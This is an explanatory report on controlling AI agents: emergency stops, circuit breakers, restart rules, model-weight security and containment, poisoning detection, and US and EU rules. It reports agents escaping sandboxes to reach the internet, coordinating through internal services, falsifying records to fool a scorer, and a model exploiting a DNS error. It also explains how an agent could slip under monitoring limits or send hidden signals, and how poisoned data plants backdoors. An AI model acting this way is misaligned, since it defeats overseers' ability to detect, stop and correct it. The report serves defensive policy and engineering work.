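An emergency stop also needs someone available to trigger it. If two officers are each reachable 95% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, a stop that needs only one of them can be triggered 99.75% of the time, and a stop that needs both can be triggered 90.25% of the time.

| Who must act | Stop available | Hours a year without a stop |
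|---|---|---|
| Both officers | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | About 854 |
| Either officer | 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75% | About 22 |

Requiring both officers to approve a stop would leave the utility unable to stop the agent for the equivalent of five weeks a year. Multi-party authorization is therefore a good rule for dangerous actions and for restarting, but a bad one for stopping. Letting either officer stop the agent alone would lead to more mistaken stops. If each officer would wrongly stop it once every two years, the utility should expect one mistaken stop a year, which is a minor drawback where stopping is safe.

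The 22-hour figure is also optimistic, because a storm that brings down the telephone network could make both officers unreachable just when the grid is in trouble. The Cloud Security Alliance plans to have assessors check that kill switches "function under pressure", and those checks should include a storm that cuts off the phones.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can suspend an agent without waiting for a person to act. It measures something, such as the number of commands per minute, and trips when the value crosses a limit, but that limit is hard to choose.

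A common method is to set it a number of standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation measures how much a value normally varies. On normally distributed data, which follow the familiar bell curve, a value is more than three standard deviations above the average about 0.135% of the time. That sounds rare, but a breaker that checks every minute makes 1,440 checks a day:

1,440 × 0.00135 ≈ 1.9 false alarms a day.

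This figure counts only false alarms from unusually high values. If the breaker also trips on unusually low values, the figure doubles to 3.9 false alarms a day. A utility that watches ten unrelated measurements, each with its own breaker that trips only on high values, would have about 19 false alarms a day.

Raising the limit solves the problem only if the data follow the bell curve. Activity on computer systems often comes in bursts, so extreme values are more common than the curve predicts. The last column of the next table uses a Laplace distribution with the same average and standard deviation but more frequent extreme values.

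| Limit above the average | False alarms, bell curve | False alarms, Laplace distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1.9 a day | 10 a day |
| 4 standard deviations | One every 22 days | 2.5 a day |
| 5 standard deviations | One every 6.6 years | One every 1.6 days |

At five standard deviations, the two assumptions differ by a factor of about 1,500. A standard that sets the limit at three or five standard deviations therefore doesn't determine how often the breaker trips. The utility has to count from its own records how often each limit would have tripped the breaker in, say, the past year.

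Another option is to trip only after two high readings in a row. With a limit of three standard deviations and independent readings that follow a bell curve, this reduces false alarms to about one a year. It also delays the stop by a minute, during which an agent that takes ten actions a second would take 600 more. The real number of false alarms would be higher because readings are rarely independent. If a storm makes one minute busy, the next will probably be busy too.

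As with approval fatigue, frequent false alarms make people less careful. Staff who have to restart the agent twice a day for no reason will soon restart it without checking why it stopped, and may ask an engineer to raise the limit or disconnect the breaker.

Statistical limits are also weak against an agent that searches for ways around them. The agent can stay just below the limit. If the system keeps recalculating what is normal from recent data, the agent can also raise the average by increasing its activity slowly.

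Fixed limits don't have this weakness. If a breaker trips when more than 20,000 customers are disconnected, ordinary variation below that number never triggers it, and the agent can't shift the limit by behaving oddly for a month. A breaker can also trip on a single event, such as the agent trying to use the forbidden maintenance account. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, and got through by 26 May. A breaker that suspended them after the failed attempt would have given staff more than two weeks to investigate. It might also have suspended many harmless runs, because software often tries to fetch things it isn't allowed to, and someone would have had to separate the accidents from the deliberate attempts.

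The utility probably needs both fixed and statistical limits. Fixed limits should guard against the outcomes it already fears. Statistical limits can flag behaviour that nobody predicted, and in most cases they only need to alert an engineer, without suspending the agent.

### Systems that are dangerous to halt

Stopping an AI system isn't always safe. Suppose the grid agent is moving a district from one line to another. It has opened the switch on the old line and is about to close the switch on the new one when somebody presses the emergency stop. The district now has no power, and the stopped agent can't restore it. If the agent was also balancing generators, the frequency of the whole grid may begin to drift.

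False alarms make this worse. A breaker that trips 1.9 times a day trips about 710 times a year. If one halt in a thousand causes a blackout, the breaker will cause one about every 17 months. The utility would be safer without that breaker unless the agent would otherwise cause blackouts at least that often, or much bigger ones.

The answer is to separate the agent from the thing it controls. A stop should remove the agent's authority over the grid while the grid goes on running under something simpler. Engineers have dealt with this problem for a long time, and the catalogue has several controls for it:

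- Safe mode (CP-12) restricts a system to selected functions when certain conditions occur. *CP-12 Safe Mode*, a copy of the NIST text, gives nuclear power plants and air traffic control as examples of systems that need it. The change can be automatic or manual.
- Fail-safe procedures (SI-17) tell the system and its staff what to do after a failure, such as a loss of communication with a facility. According to Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, the right step may be to shut down, to restart, to restore earlier settings, to call somebody, or to do nothing.
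- Failing in a known state (SC-24) means that a system which breaks down ends up in a condition that its designers chose. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* explains that this can prevent injury and damage to property, and that saving information about the system's state makes it easier to restart.

Of these controls, only SC-24 is included in a baseline, and only in the high baseline. The operator of an ordinary high-impact system therefore has to plan for it to fail safely, but doesn't have to plan a reduced mode in which it can keep running.

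The utility could combine these approaches for the grid agent. When someone presses the stop button, the gateway stops accepting new commands from the agent. It then finishes or reverses any switching sequence under way, following a rule that engineers wrote for that sequence. A conventional controller takes over balancing the generators, and the engineers on duty receive a list of what the agent did in its last ten minutes. The agent loses its authority in well under a second, but the lines may take several minutes to reach a stable arrangement. A 60-second deadline should apply only to removing the agent's authority, because applying it to the lines as well would give the utility a reason to abandon a sequence halfway.

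The objection still has some force because stopping the agent safely requires an adequate fallback. A conventional controller can probably run the grid less efficiently for a day. But the utility may retire that controller to save money after two years without incident, and engineers who no longer balance the grid by hand will forget how. Nobody would then dare to press the stop button, even though it still worked. A utility that wants to keep the option of stopping the agent has to pay to maintain the old controller and have its engineers regularly run the grid without the agent.

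Some tasks may also have no safe fallback, for example because conditions change faster than any simpler system can handle. The operator would then have no safe way to stop an agent doing the task. Since agents' behaviour is so uncertain, that seems a good reason not to give the task to an agent if failure could cause a catastrophe.

### Restarting

After a stop, there is pressure to restart because the utility is running its grid less efficiently or a developer's expensive computers are idle. The draft requires joint approval to slow this decision down. Unlike a delay in stopping, a delay in restarting is usually safe once a good fallback is running.

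In ordinary practice, one senior official can authorise a system to operate. NIST's catalogue also includes two forms of joint authorization, one with several officials from the same organisation and one with at least one official from outside it. Both apply to the general decision to operate a system. The draft applies joint authorization to every restart after a stop.

When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, its agents regained internet access within about a day. Requiring two people to approve the restart would not have prevented this if both had asked only whether the known flaw was fixed.

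Approvers should therefore ask why the agent bypassed its limits, whether it would do so again if it met the same obstacle, and what it left behind. A clean copy of the agent is not enough if its environment still contains something like the key material that OpenAI's agents left on the package service. If nobody can answer these questions, the utility can restart the agent with fewer permissions. For example, the agent might spend a week recommending switching plans that engineers carry out themselves, which limits the harm and provides some evidence about its behaviour.

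Joint authorization fits catastrophic risks best when one of the approvers is an outside official, because outsiders would bear most of the harm. For the grid agent, this official could come from the operator of the neighbouring network, whose customers might lose power if the restart went wrong. The official would have little to gain from a hasty restart, but might be too cautious, since the neighbour doesn't share the savings from running the agent. The utility and its neighbour would have to agree beforehand on what evidence is enough to justify a restart.

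## Containment and protection of model weights

Action limits, approval rules and emergency stops work from outside the model, so anyone who copies the model's weights gets the model without these controls. A developer therefore has to stop thieves from taking the weights and stop the model from copying itself or reaching systems it should not access.

### Why weights need special protection

Changing a stolen password makes it useless to the thief, but a developer has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights. The weights are a file of numbers, and a copy works as well as the original for as long as the thief keeps it. The developer can't monitor, update or switch off the copy. Classifiers that block dangerous requests run on the developer's servers, so they don't screen requests to the copy. The copy keeps its training to refuse such requests, but the thief can remove this with further training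 for far less than the model cost to make.

Like leaked medical records, stolen model weights can't be recalled. But a thief can keep using a model for new work, such as finding software flaws, whereas a record reveals only what it contains. Backups and recovery plans don't help once someone has stolen a copy. The threat shrinks a little over time as newer models overtake the stolen one. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, which a criminal gang might struggle to get but a state would not.

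Developers have a stronger motive to prevent theft of model weights than to prevent most harm to outsiders, because theft would lose them a valuable asset to a competitor. But a thief could do far more harm with the model than the developer would lose, so developers still have an incentive to spend too little on protecting the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

FIPS 199 rates a system by the damage a failure could do, whereas RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* rates a developer's protection by the strongest attacker it could withstand. The report mapped 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

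| Level | Strongest attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
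| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

NIST's baselines leave out insiders and advanced persistent threats, so a developer could implement the whole high baseline and still fall short of SL3.

A developer's security level can also drop while its defences stay the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If AI tools let ten criminals do the work of 100 people, a defence built for SL3 will face something close to an SL4 attack.

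The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes staff from AI developers, considers current best practice to be below SL5. It expects that developers, on their present course, will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### The SL5 Standard

The task force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is an overlay on NIST's catalogue. It reprints each NIST control it changes and adds guidance or fills in a blank, so a security team can see what is new. A working copy updated in June 2026 is still version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in it.

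These 43 controls are only the measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The complete overlay is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information. By contrast, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), a plan for one of its AI overlays, assumes the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline. A developer that added the 43 controls to a moderate baseline would have very strong protection in some places but ordinary gaps in others.

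| SL5 measure | NIST control it changes | Baselines with that control | What the SL5 draft specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Boundary protection (SC-7) | All three | No connection to any outside network |
| Weight enclaves | Isolation of system components (SC-7(21)) | High | A separate area for every system that handles the weights directly |
| Approved code only | Authorised software (CM-7(5)) | Moderate and high | In the enclaves, only tested and signed code runs |
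| Cap on outbound data | Prevention of exfiltration (SC-7(10)) | None | A limit that hardware enforces |
| Two-person rule | Dual authorization (AC-3(2)) | None | One of the two must come from the most heavily vetted staff |
| Two encryptors | Heterogeneity (SC-29) | None | Devices from different suppliers, one after the other |

The air-gapped network can cover several sites but has no link to the internet. It contains the weight enclaves, each in a single building, where models train and run. Researchers can't program interactively in an enclave. They write and test their code elsewhere, and it needs a cryptographic signature before it can run in the enclave.

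Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row. They come from different suppliers, so a single hidden flaw is unlikely to compromise both.

The building rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for classified work. They ban windows and wireless devices, and require two interlocking doors at each entrance so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. At least two cleared people must be present at all times. Shielding keeps electronic signals from leaking through the walls. The racks that hold the most sensitive computers need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

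### Limiting how fast data can leave

The cap on outbound data is the least familiar of these measures. Thiergart and colleagues rely on the size of the weights. If hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave each second, stealing such a large file takes a long time even if nobody notices. Ordinary tools against data theft try to recognise stolen data in normal traffic, where a skilled attacker can disguise it.

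The draft gives no number for the cap, because the right one depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the cap is one megabit (a million bits) a second. Copying them takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

A thief could steal the weights faster by compressing them first. Engineers often store each number less precisely to save space, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality. The developer should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful.

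| Size of the copy | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 93 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 250 gigabytes, after compression | 23 days | 5.6 hours | 3.3 minutes |

An SL5 attacker can spend years on an operation and could wait 93 days, but a transfer that fast would use the whole connection and block the developer's own traffic, which staff would notice. A thief who can hide in only 10% of the traffic needs about two and a half years to take the full terabyte. At 1%, the theft takes 25 years, and the model will be obsolete long before then. The cap therefore works best with traffic monitoring, which determines how much of the connection a thief can use unnoticed.

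A low cap also restricts legitimate work. A token of text is roughly 32 bits, so a connection capped at one megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens each second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 625 agents, roughly half the number on the message board in July. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the output, the same connection could serve about 6,250 agents.

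The cap on the rate of outbound data does not protect secrets that take up little space. Ten megabytes of research code could be sent out in 80 seconds, and a rival could train an imitation on a model's answers without taking the weights. The air gap has to protect against both. A person could also carry a terabyte out in a pocket, which is one reason for the doors and the two-person rule.

### Whether defences against thieves contain the model

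The cap on outbound data slows a model sending out its own weights as much as it slows a thief. An effective air gap would also have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. Thiergart and colleagues are right that defences against theft and defences against misaligned models largely overlap, even though this version of their work has no measures specific to misaligned models.

But unlike a thief, the model is already inside the network. The draft's main use case is a developer whose models do AI research. Those models write code and run experiments on isolated machines in the wider SL5 network, and some of that code runs without full human review. A model could sabotage an experiment or plant a flaw in its successor without leaving the network. Agents could also coordinate through a shared internal service, as they did at OpenAI, without an internet connection.

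Removing the model's reasoning from its output, as recommended, saves bandwidth, but it may make a misbehaving model harder to catch because a monitor outside the enclave would have only the answers to check. The developer could run the monitor inside the enclave and send out only its alerts, which take up almost no bandwidth, but a standard for misaligned models should require this explicitly.

The draft does consider the model as an attacker when it explains why the racks are shielded. The shielding guards against eavesdroppers, and also against an advanced model that sends hidden messages by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. The danger of such messages is remote compared with that of an agent misusing its ordinary permissions.

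An air gap is also impossible for many models in use. The utility's grid agent has to receive sensor readings and send commands, and customers have to be able to reach a chatbot. In these cases, SL5 can protect the developer's copy of the weights, but the gateway and the relays have to limit the grid agent's actions.

### The draft annex's controls on changing and copying agents

The draft annex of March 2026 covers some of what the SL5 draft leaves out. It includes controls for listing an AI system's capabilities, for systems that modify themselves, and for systems that create new agents, each of which has a counterpart in ordinary security.

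| Draft annex | Nearest SP 800-53 control | Baselines | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability inventory | Component inventory (CM-8) | All three | Lists what the system can do, as well as its parts |
| Limits on self-modification | Change control (CM-3) | Moderate and high | The system may be the one making the change |
| Limits on creating agents | Account management (AC-2) | All three | The system may be the one creating the account |

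A capability inventory is useful because it lists what a system can do, which a parts list may not show. The utility's parts list might include one agent, one gateway and one maintenance account without showing that the agent can reach the account. But the inventory can contain only the abilities that somebody has found, so the utility should treat it as a list of known dangers and keep blocking any action that nobody has approved.

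Limits on self-modification have to cover an agent's stored instructions, notes and tools as well as its weights, because the agent can change its behaviour by editing any of them. Signed code in a weight enclave would stop the agent from retraining itself there, but not from rewriting its notes. Banning all such edits would make many agents useless, because they need notes for long tasks. The utility could let its agent write notes freely while keeping the instructions and permissions in files that the agent can't alter.

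The control is harder to apply when a developer uses models to do AI research, because those models help build their successors. A ban would stop this work. The developer could instead require human review of the models' changes before using them to train a new model.

New agents are dangerous because they can multiply. If every agent starts one copy a minute, a single agent becomes 1,024 in ten minutes. If a limit of 20,000 disconnected customers applies to each copy of the grid agent separately, 20 copies could cut off all 400,000 customers without any copy exceeding its limit. New agents should therefore share a single set of limits with the agent that created them, and stop when it stops.

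### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI's changes since July show how hard containment is in practice. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company first paused research-cluster workloads that let models run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. In August, OpenAI described controls designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not, on its own, give access to the internet. It also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent privileges.

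Containment partly failed on 20 September, when a research model in training found an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report, adds that the model had contacted an outside chatbot, and that training resumed on 1 October with models cut off from the internet.

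*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models in training now use a stored copy of the web. Several layers of isolation surround them: sandboxes with few permissions, virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one), and network and cloud boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company then used its strongest models to attack the boundaries, and the models found weaknesses. Such an attack is a much harder test than checking whether the firewall is on, and more developers should run one before training a model.

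OpenAI also built a central way to stop research jobs, called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job gets an identification number from Control Room. If the job uses agents, it must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that it is acceptably safe.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model.
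3. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a person has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The stop is complete within 35 seconds of the order, which would meet the draft annex's 60-second limit for the jobs it covers. It doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or on each researcher's code. If Control Room breaks down, models produce no output until it works again. This is safe in research, where an idle computer only costs money, but it wouldn't be safe for the grid agent.

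Control Room's 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running after the model stops. If an agent has already started a program that copies files, stopping the agent won't necessarily stop the program, so the isolation around the program still has to hold. OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no count of false alarms.

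Detection depends on a second model that watches each frontier training run and can send Control Room a request to stop the run. OpenAI credits this monitor with finding the September incident. That detection was a success and a clear improvement on July, but the agent had already escaped its isolation, so the monitor served as a second line of defence.

OpenAI's post of 18 November divides a model's life into three stages, and the main protection changes from one to the next.

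| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | A stored copy of the web | Layers of isolation |
| Use inside OpenAI | Potentially the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment training, system safeguards and live monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment |

Safety reviews are still developing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It treats full safety cases, with the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

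The middle stage seems the weakest. A model used inside the company may have access to its code and infrastructure, and its containment depends heavily on training and monitoring. Under the SL5 draft, a covered model in internal use would stay on the air-gapped network. OpenAI may have good reasons for the difference, since an assistant that can't read messages or search the internet is much less useful to its staff. But the newest models would then be closest to the company's most valuable systems while there is still little evidence about how they behave.

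Outsiders can't yet judge how well these layers work together. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, but they have not yet published their reports.

### The cost to research

Help Net Security reports that the new requirements caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's frontier research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring uses a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If that is right, a training run that would take 80 days on the whole cluster would take 100. The 11-day halt in September was shorter than that 20-day delay, but it affected several projects at once.

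The SL5 draft could be more disruptive because large training runs increasingly use computers at several sites, which exchange huge amounts of data. The draft forbids direct network links between weight enclaves and requires couriers with encrypted drives for transfers above the cap. A terabyte that crosses a 10-gigabit link in 13 minutes might take a day by courier. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make training across sites infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether two encryptors could make a long-distance link safe enough.

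These costs are easiest to justify for models that could do catastrophic harm if stolen, and the draft lets each developer decide which models those are. This discretion makes the standard affordable, but it also gives a developer racing its competitors a reason to decide that its newest model doesn't qualify.

### Vetting staff

All the technical measures rely on a small group of trusted people, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet them well enough. Their draft uses a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, but the company may check the answers only against sources it can lawfully use. The company would screen its most trusted staff again every 13 months, though state privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the government would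 have to take part.

The two-person rule reduces the risk without removing it. Suppose a developer has 50 custodians of the weights, and a foreign service has recruited two. If the developer picks a random pair for each daily shift, there are 1,225 possible pairs, so the two recruits would work together on average about once every 3.4 years. That is very good protection against a criminal who wants quick money, but an SL5 attacker can wait that long.

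The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer certify that its buildings meet the rules. In government, accreditation comes from an official who doesn't depend on the company's profits. Theft of the weights could harm people far outside the company, so an independent inspector seems necessary at this level. Arranging one would be much easier than having the government vet every employee.

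### Detecting adversarial data

An air gap can't keep out everything, because training data has to come in. An attacker who can't steal a model might instead create a backdoor by planting text in that data, so that the finished model behaves badly when a certain phrase appears in its input. The stored copy of the web that OpenAI's models use poses the same kind of risk, since anyone could have written the pages before OpenAI saved them.

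Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used 250 malicious documents to put backdoors into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of model size. They also report that a lone security researcher put text into public code repositories that let users bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

So few documents are very hard to find by sampling. Suppose a developer collects a billion documents, 250 of them malicious, and has people read a random million. The chance that they read even one of the 250 is

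1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

At one minute per document, this takes about eight years of one person's working time. The readers might also fail to recognise the malicious document.

Under the SL5 draft, all outside data stays in a separate staging area until automatic screening clears it, and people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. This gives the developer a chance to stop attacks it recognises. But someone who knows how a filter works can write text that passes it, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors don't work well enough against sophisticated attackers and that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem.

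Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers give too little attention to tampering compared with theft. They recommend checking the finished model as well as its data, and monitoring its behaviour in use in case both checks fail. For SL5, this means that a developer could guard the weights perfectly and still have a model that somebody else has altered. Until detection of tampering improves, developers should limit what even their best-protected models can do on the internal network.

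## What laws, standards and developers' frameworks require

Most of the controls described so far come from proposals and drafts. As of December 2026, the main laws on catastrophic AI risk require very few of them. The American state laws mostly require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it.

| Instrument | Who must comply | Trigger | Main demand | Control or disclosure | In effect |
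|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 10^26 operations in training | A published safety framework; incident reports | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the published plan | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As in California | A published safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the published plan | 1 January 2027 |
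| Illinois's SB 315 | Large AI developers | Development of frontier models | An annual audit | Outside check | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations in training | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, adequate cybersecurity | A required result; the provider chooses the controls | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
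| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | As in the EU AI Act | A security goal and the measures to meet it | Named controls or equivalents | Published July 2025 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Signature | Robust internal controls; independent assessments | Voluntary principles | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| NIST's AI overlays | Organisations that apply them, mainly federal agencies | Use or development of AI | Selected SP 800-53 controls | Named controls | Still in draft |

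### California's published plans

SB 53 was the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

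The developer must then follow its framework. It may change the framework, but must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue.

A developer that makes a precise promise can break its framework by doing something a vaguer promise would allow. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every access to the model weights, while another promises only to limit access to staff who need it. Both then let an administrator copy the weights to a new server without a second person's approval. The first developer has broken its framework, but the second probably hasn't, because the administrator needed access to do the job.

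This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. SB 53 limits the problem a little by listing the topics a framework must address, and journalists, customers and the state can at least see when an answer is vague. But the act doesn't require a two-person rule, a cap on outbound data or a deadline for stopping a model, so a developer can leave them out.

The act imposes a few duties whose content the developer can't choose. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

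The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the intrusion into Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. Deception by a model to get round its developer's monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified some records, mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and it is debatable whether that is enough.

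California came close to adopting a more prescriptive law in 2024. SB 1047 would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models and required them, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group instead. Two years later he signed an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

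OpenAI has since built its Control Room anyway, but California law does not require its competitors to have anything similar.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

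The shorter deadline could make a difference. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. If the intrusion had been a reportable incident under both laws, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 23 July and to California by 4 August. Another company whose agents shared the same kind of package service could have used the 12 days between those deadlines to check it.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028, a requirement the other two states lack. How much the audits achieve will depend on the standard the auditor applies. In the example of the two developers, an auditor who compared each with its own framework would report a failure at the first and none at the second.

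Two more California bills concern those who audit or certify AI. The 2025 text of AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and gives the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General recognise private bodies that certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by those models.

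SB 813's approach would let specialists update the requirements faster than a legislature can. But if several bodies compete for developers' fees, a developer can choose the one with the easiest requirements and still get the legal protection, so the state would have to be willing to withdraw its recognition from a lax body.

The federal government may restrict how states regulate AI. CBS News reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has joined a bipartisan group of state attorneys general that wants Congress to regulate large AI models.

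### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Training the smaller model in the grid example took 6 × 10^25 operations, so SB 53 doesn't cover it, but the European duties apply if its developer offers it in the EU.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike California's SB 53, the act requires the security itself to be adequate, though it doesn't define "adequate", so a developer that faithfully follows a weak plan can still break the law.

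The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains some of what the EU AI Act requires. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the act's binding duties. Signatories must state a security goal that names the kinds of attacker their protections should withstand, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This minimum is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels.

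An appendix to the code lists measures for reaching the goal, including keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights, restricting the software that can access them, and running background checks on staff with access. The appendix also covers models that might copy themselves to outside systems and training data that may have been altered. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, much as a NIST baseline allows compensating controls.

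Of the instruments already in operation, this comes closest to specifying controls for model weights. It has two limits. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The act's duties also apply only to models that a developer puts on the EU market, and most of the agents in the July intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

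European law is more specific about deployed systems that it classes as high-risk. Such a system must have a hard stop, meaning that people can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar and it comes to rest in a safe state. A two-person rule applies when police or others use AI to identify people remotely from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

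The high-risk duties do not apply yet. When they do, they might cover the grid agent if it counts as a safety component of the electricity supply, which is arguable for a system that mainly balances generators. Legislators could write precise rules for face recognition because they knew that a false match leads to a wrongful arrest and that a second look often catches the error. They had no list of typical failures for models with systemic risk, so they left the choice of controls to the developer.

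### What the developers' frameworks demand

The state laws require developers to follow their own frameworks, so the contents of those frameworks matter a great deal. The three best-known frameworks each set capability thresholds and specify safeguards for each threshold.

| Framework | Threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High capability | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release; security controls against theft |
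| | Critical capability | The same during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Significant help for people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers that block dangerous answers; security against most attackers other than leading states |
| | Greater abilities, such as help with novel weapons or automated AI research | Published risk reports that argue why the remaining risk is acceptable; a public roadmap for stronger safeguards |
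| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks | Security near SL2; a safety case before release |
| | Substantial acceleration of AI research | Security near SL3 |
| | Full automation of AI research teams | Security near SL4 |

For a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection against professionals looking for easy targets. Anthropic's standard is also meant to keep out organised criminals, such as a gang with ten experienced people and $1 million, which is beyond what Google DeepMind's recommended level is meant to stop. Google DeepMind's levels are only recommendations, however, and the company may do more.

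OpenAI's framework is the least specific about results. The Safety Advisory Group judges what "sufficiently" means, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its judgement. An appendix gives examples of what the group might consider. For misuse, these include monitoring users and limiting the most capable versions to people the company trusts. For misalignment, the company could argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that its overseers would catch it if it did not, or that the surrounding system limits what it can do. The company decides which of these arguments it needs.

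OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and still keep its protection stronger than the other developer's. The exception is understandable, because a company can't prevent a harm by withholding something the public can already get elsewhere, but it makes the level of protection depend partly on the least careful competitor.

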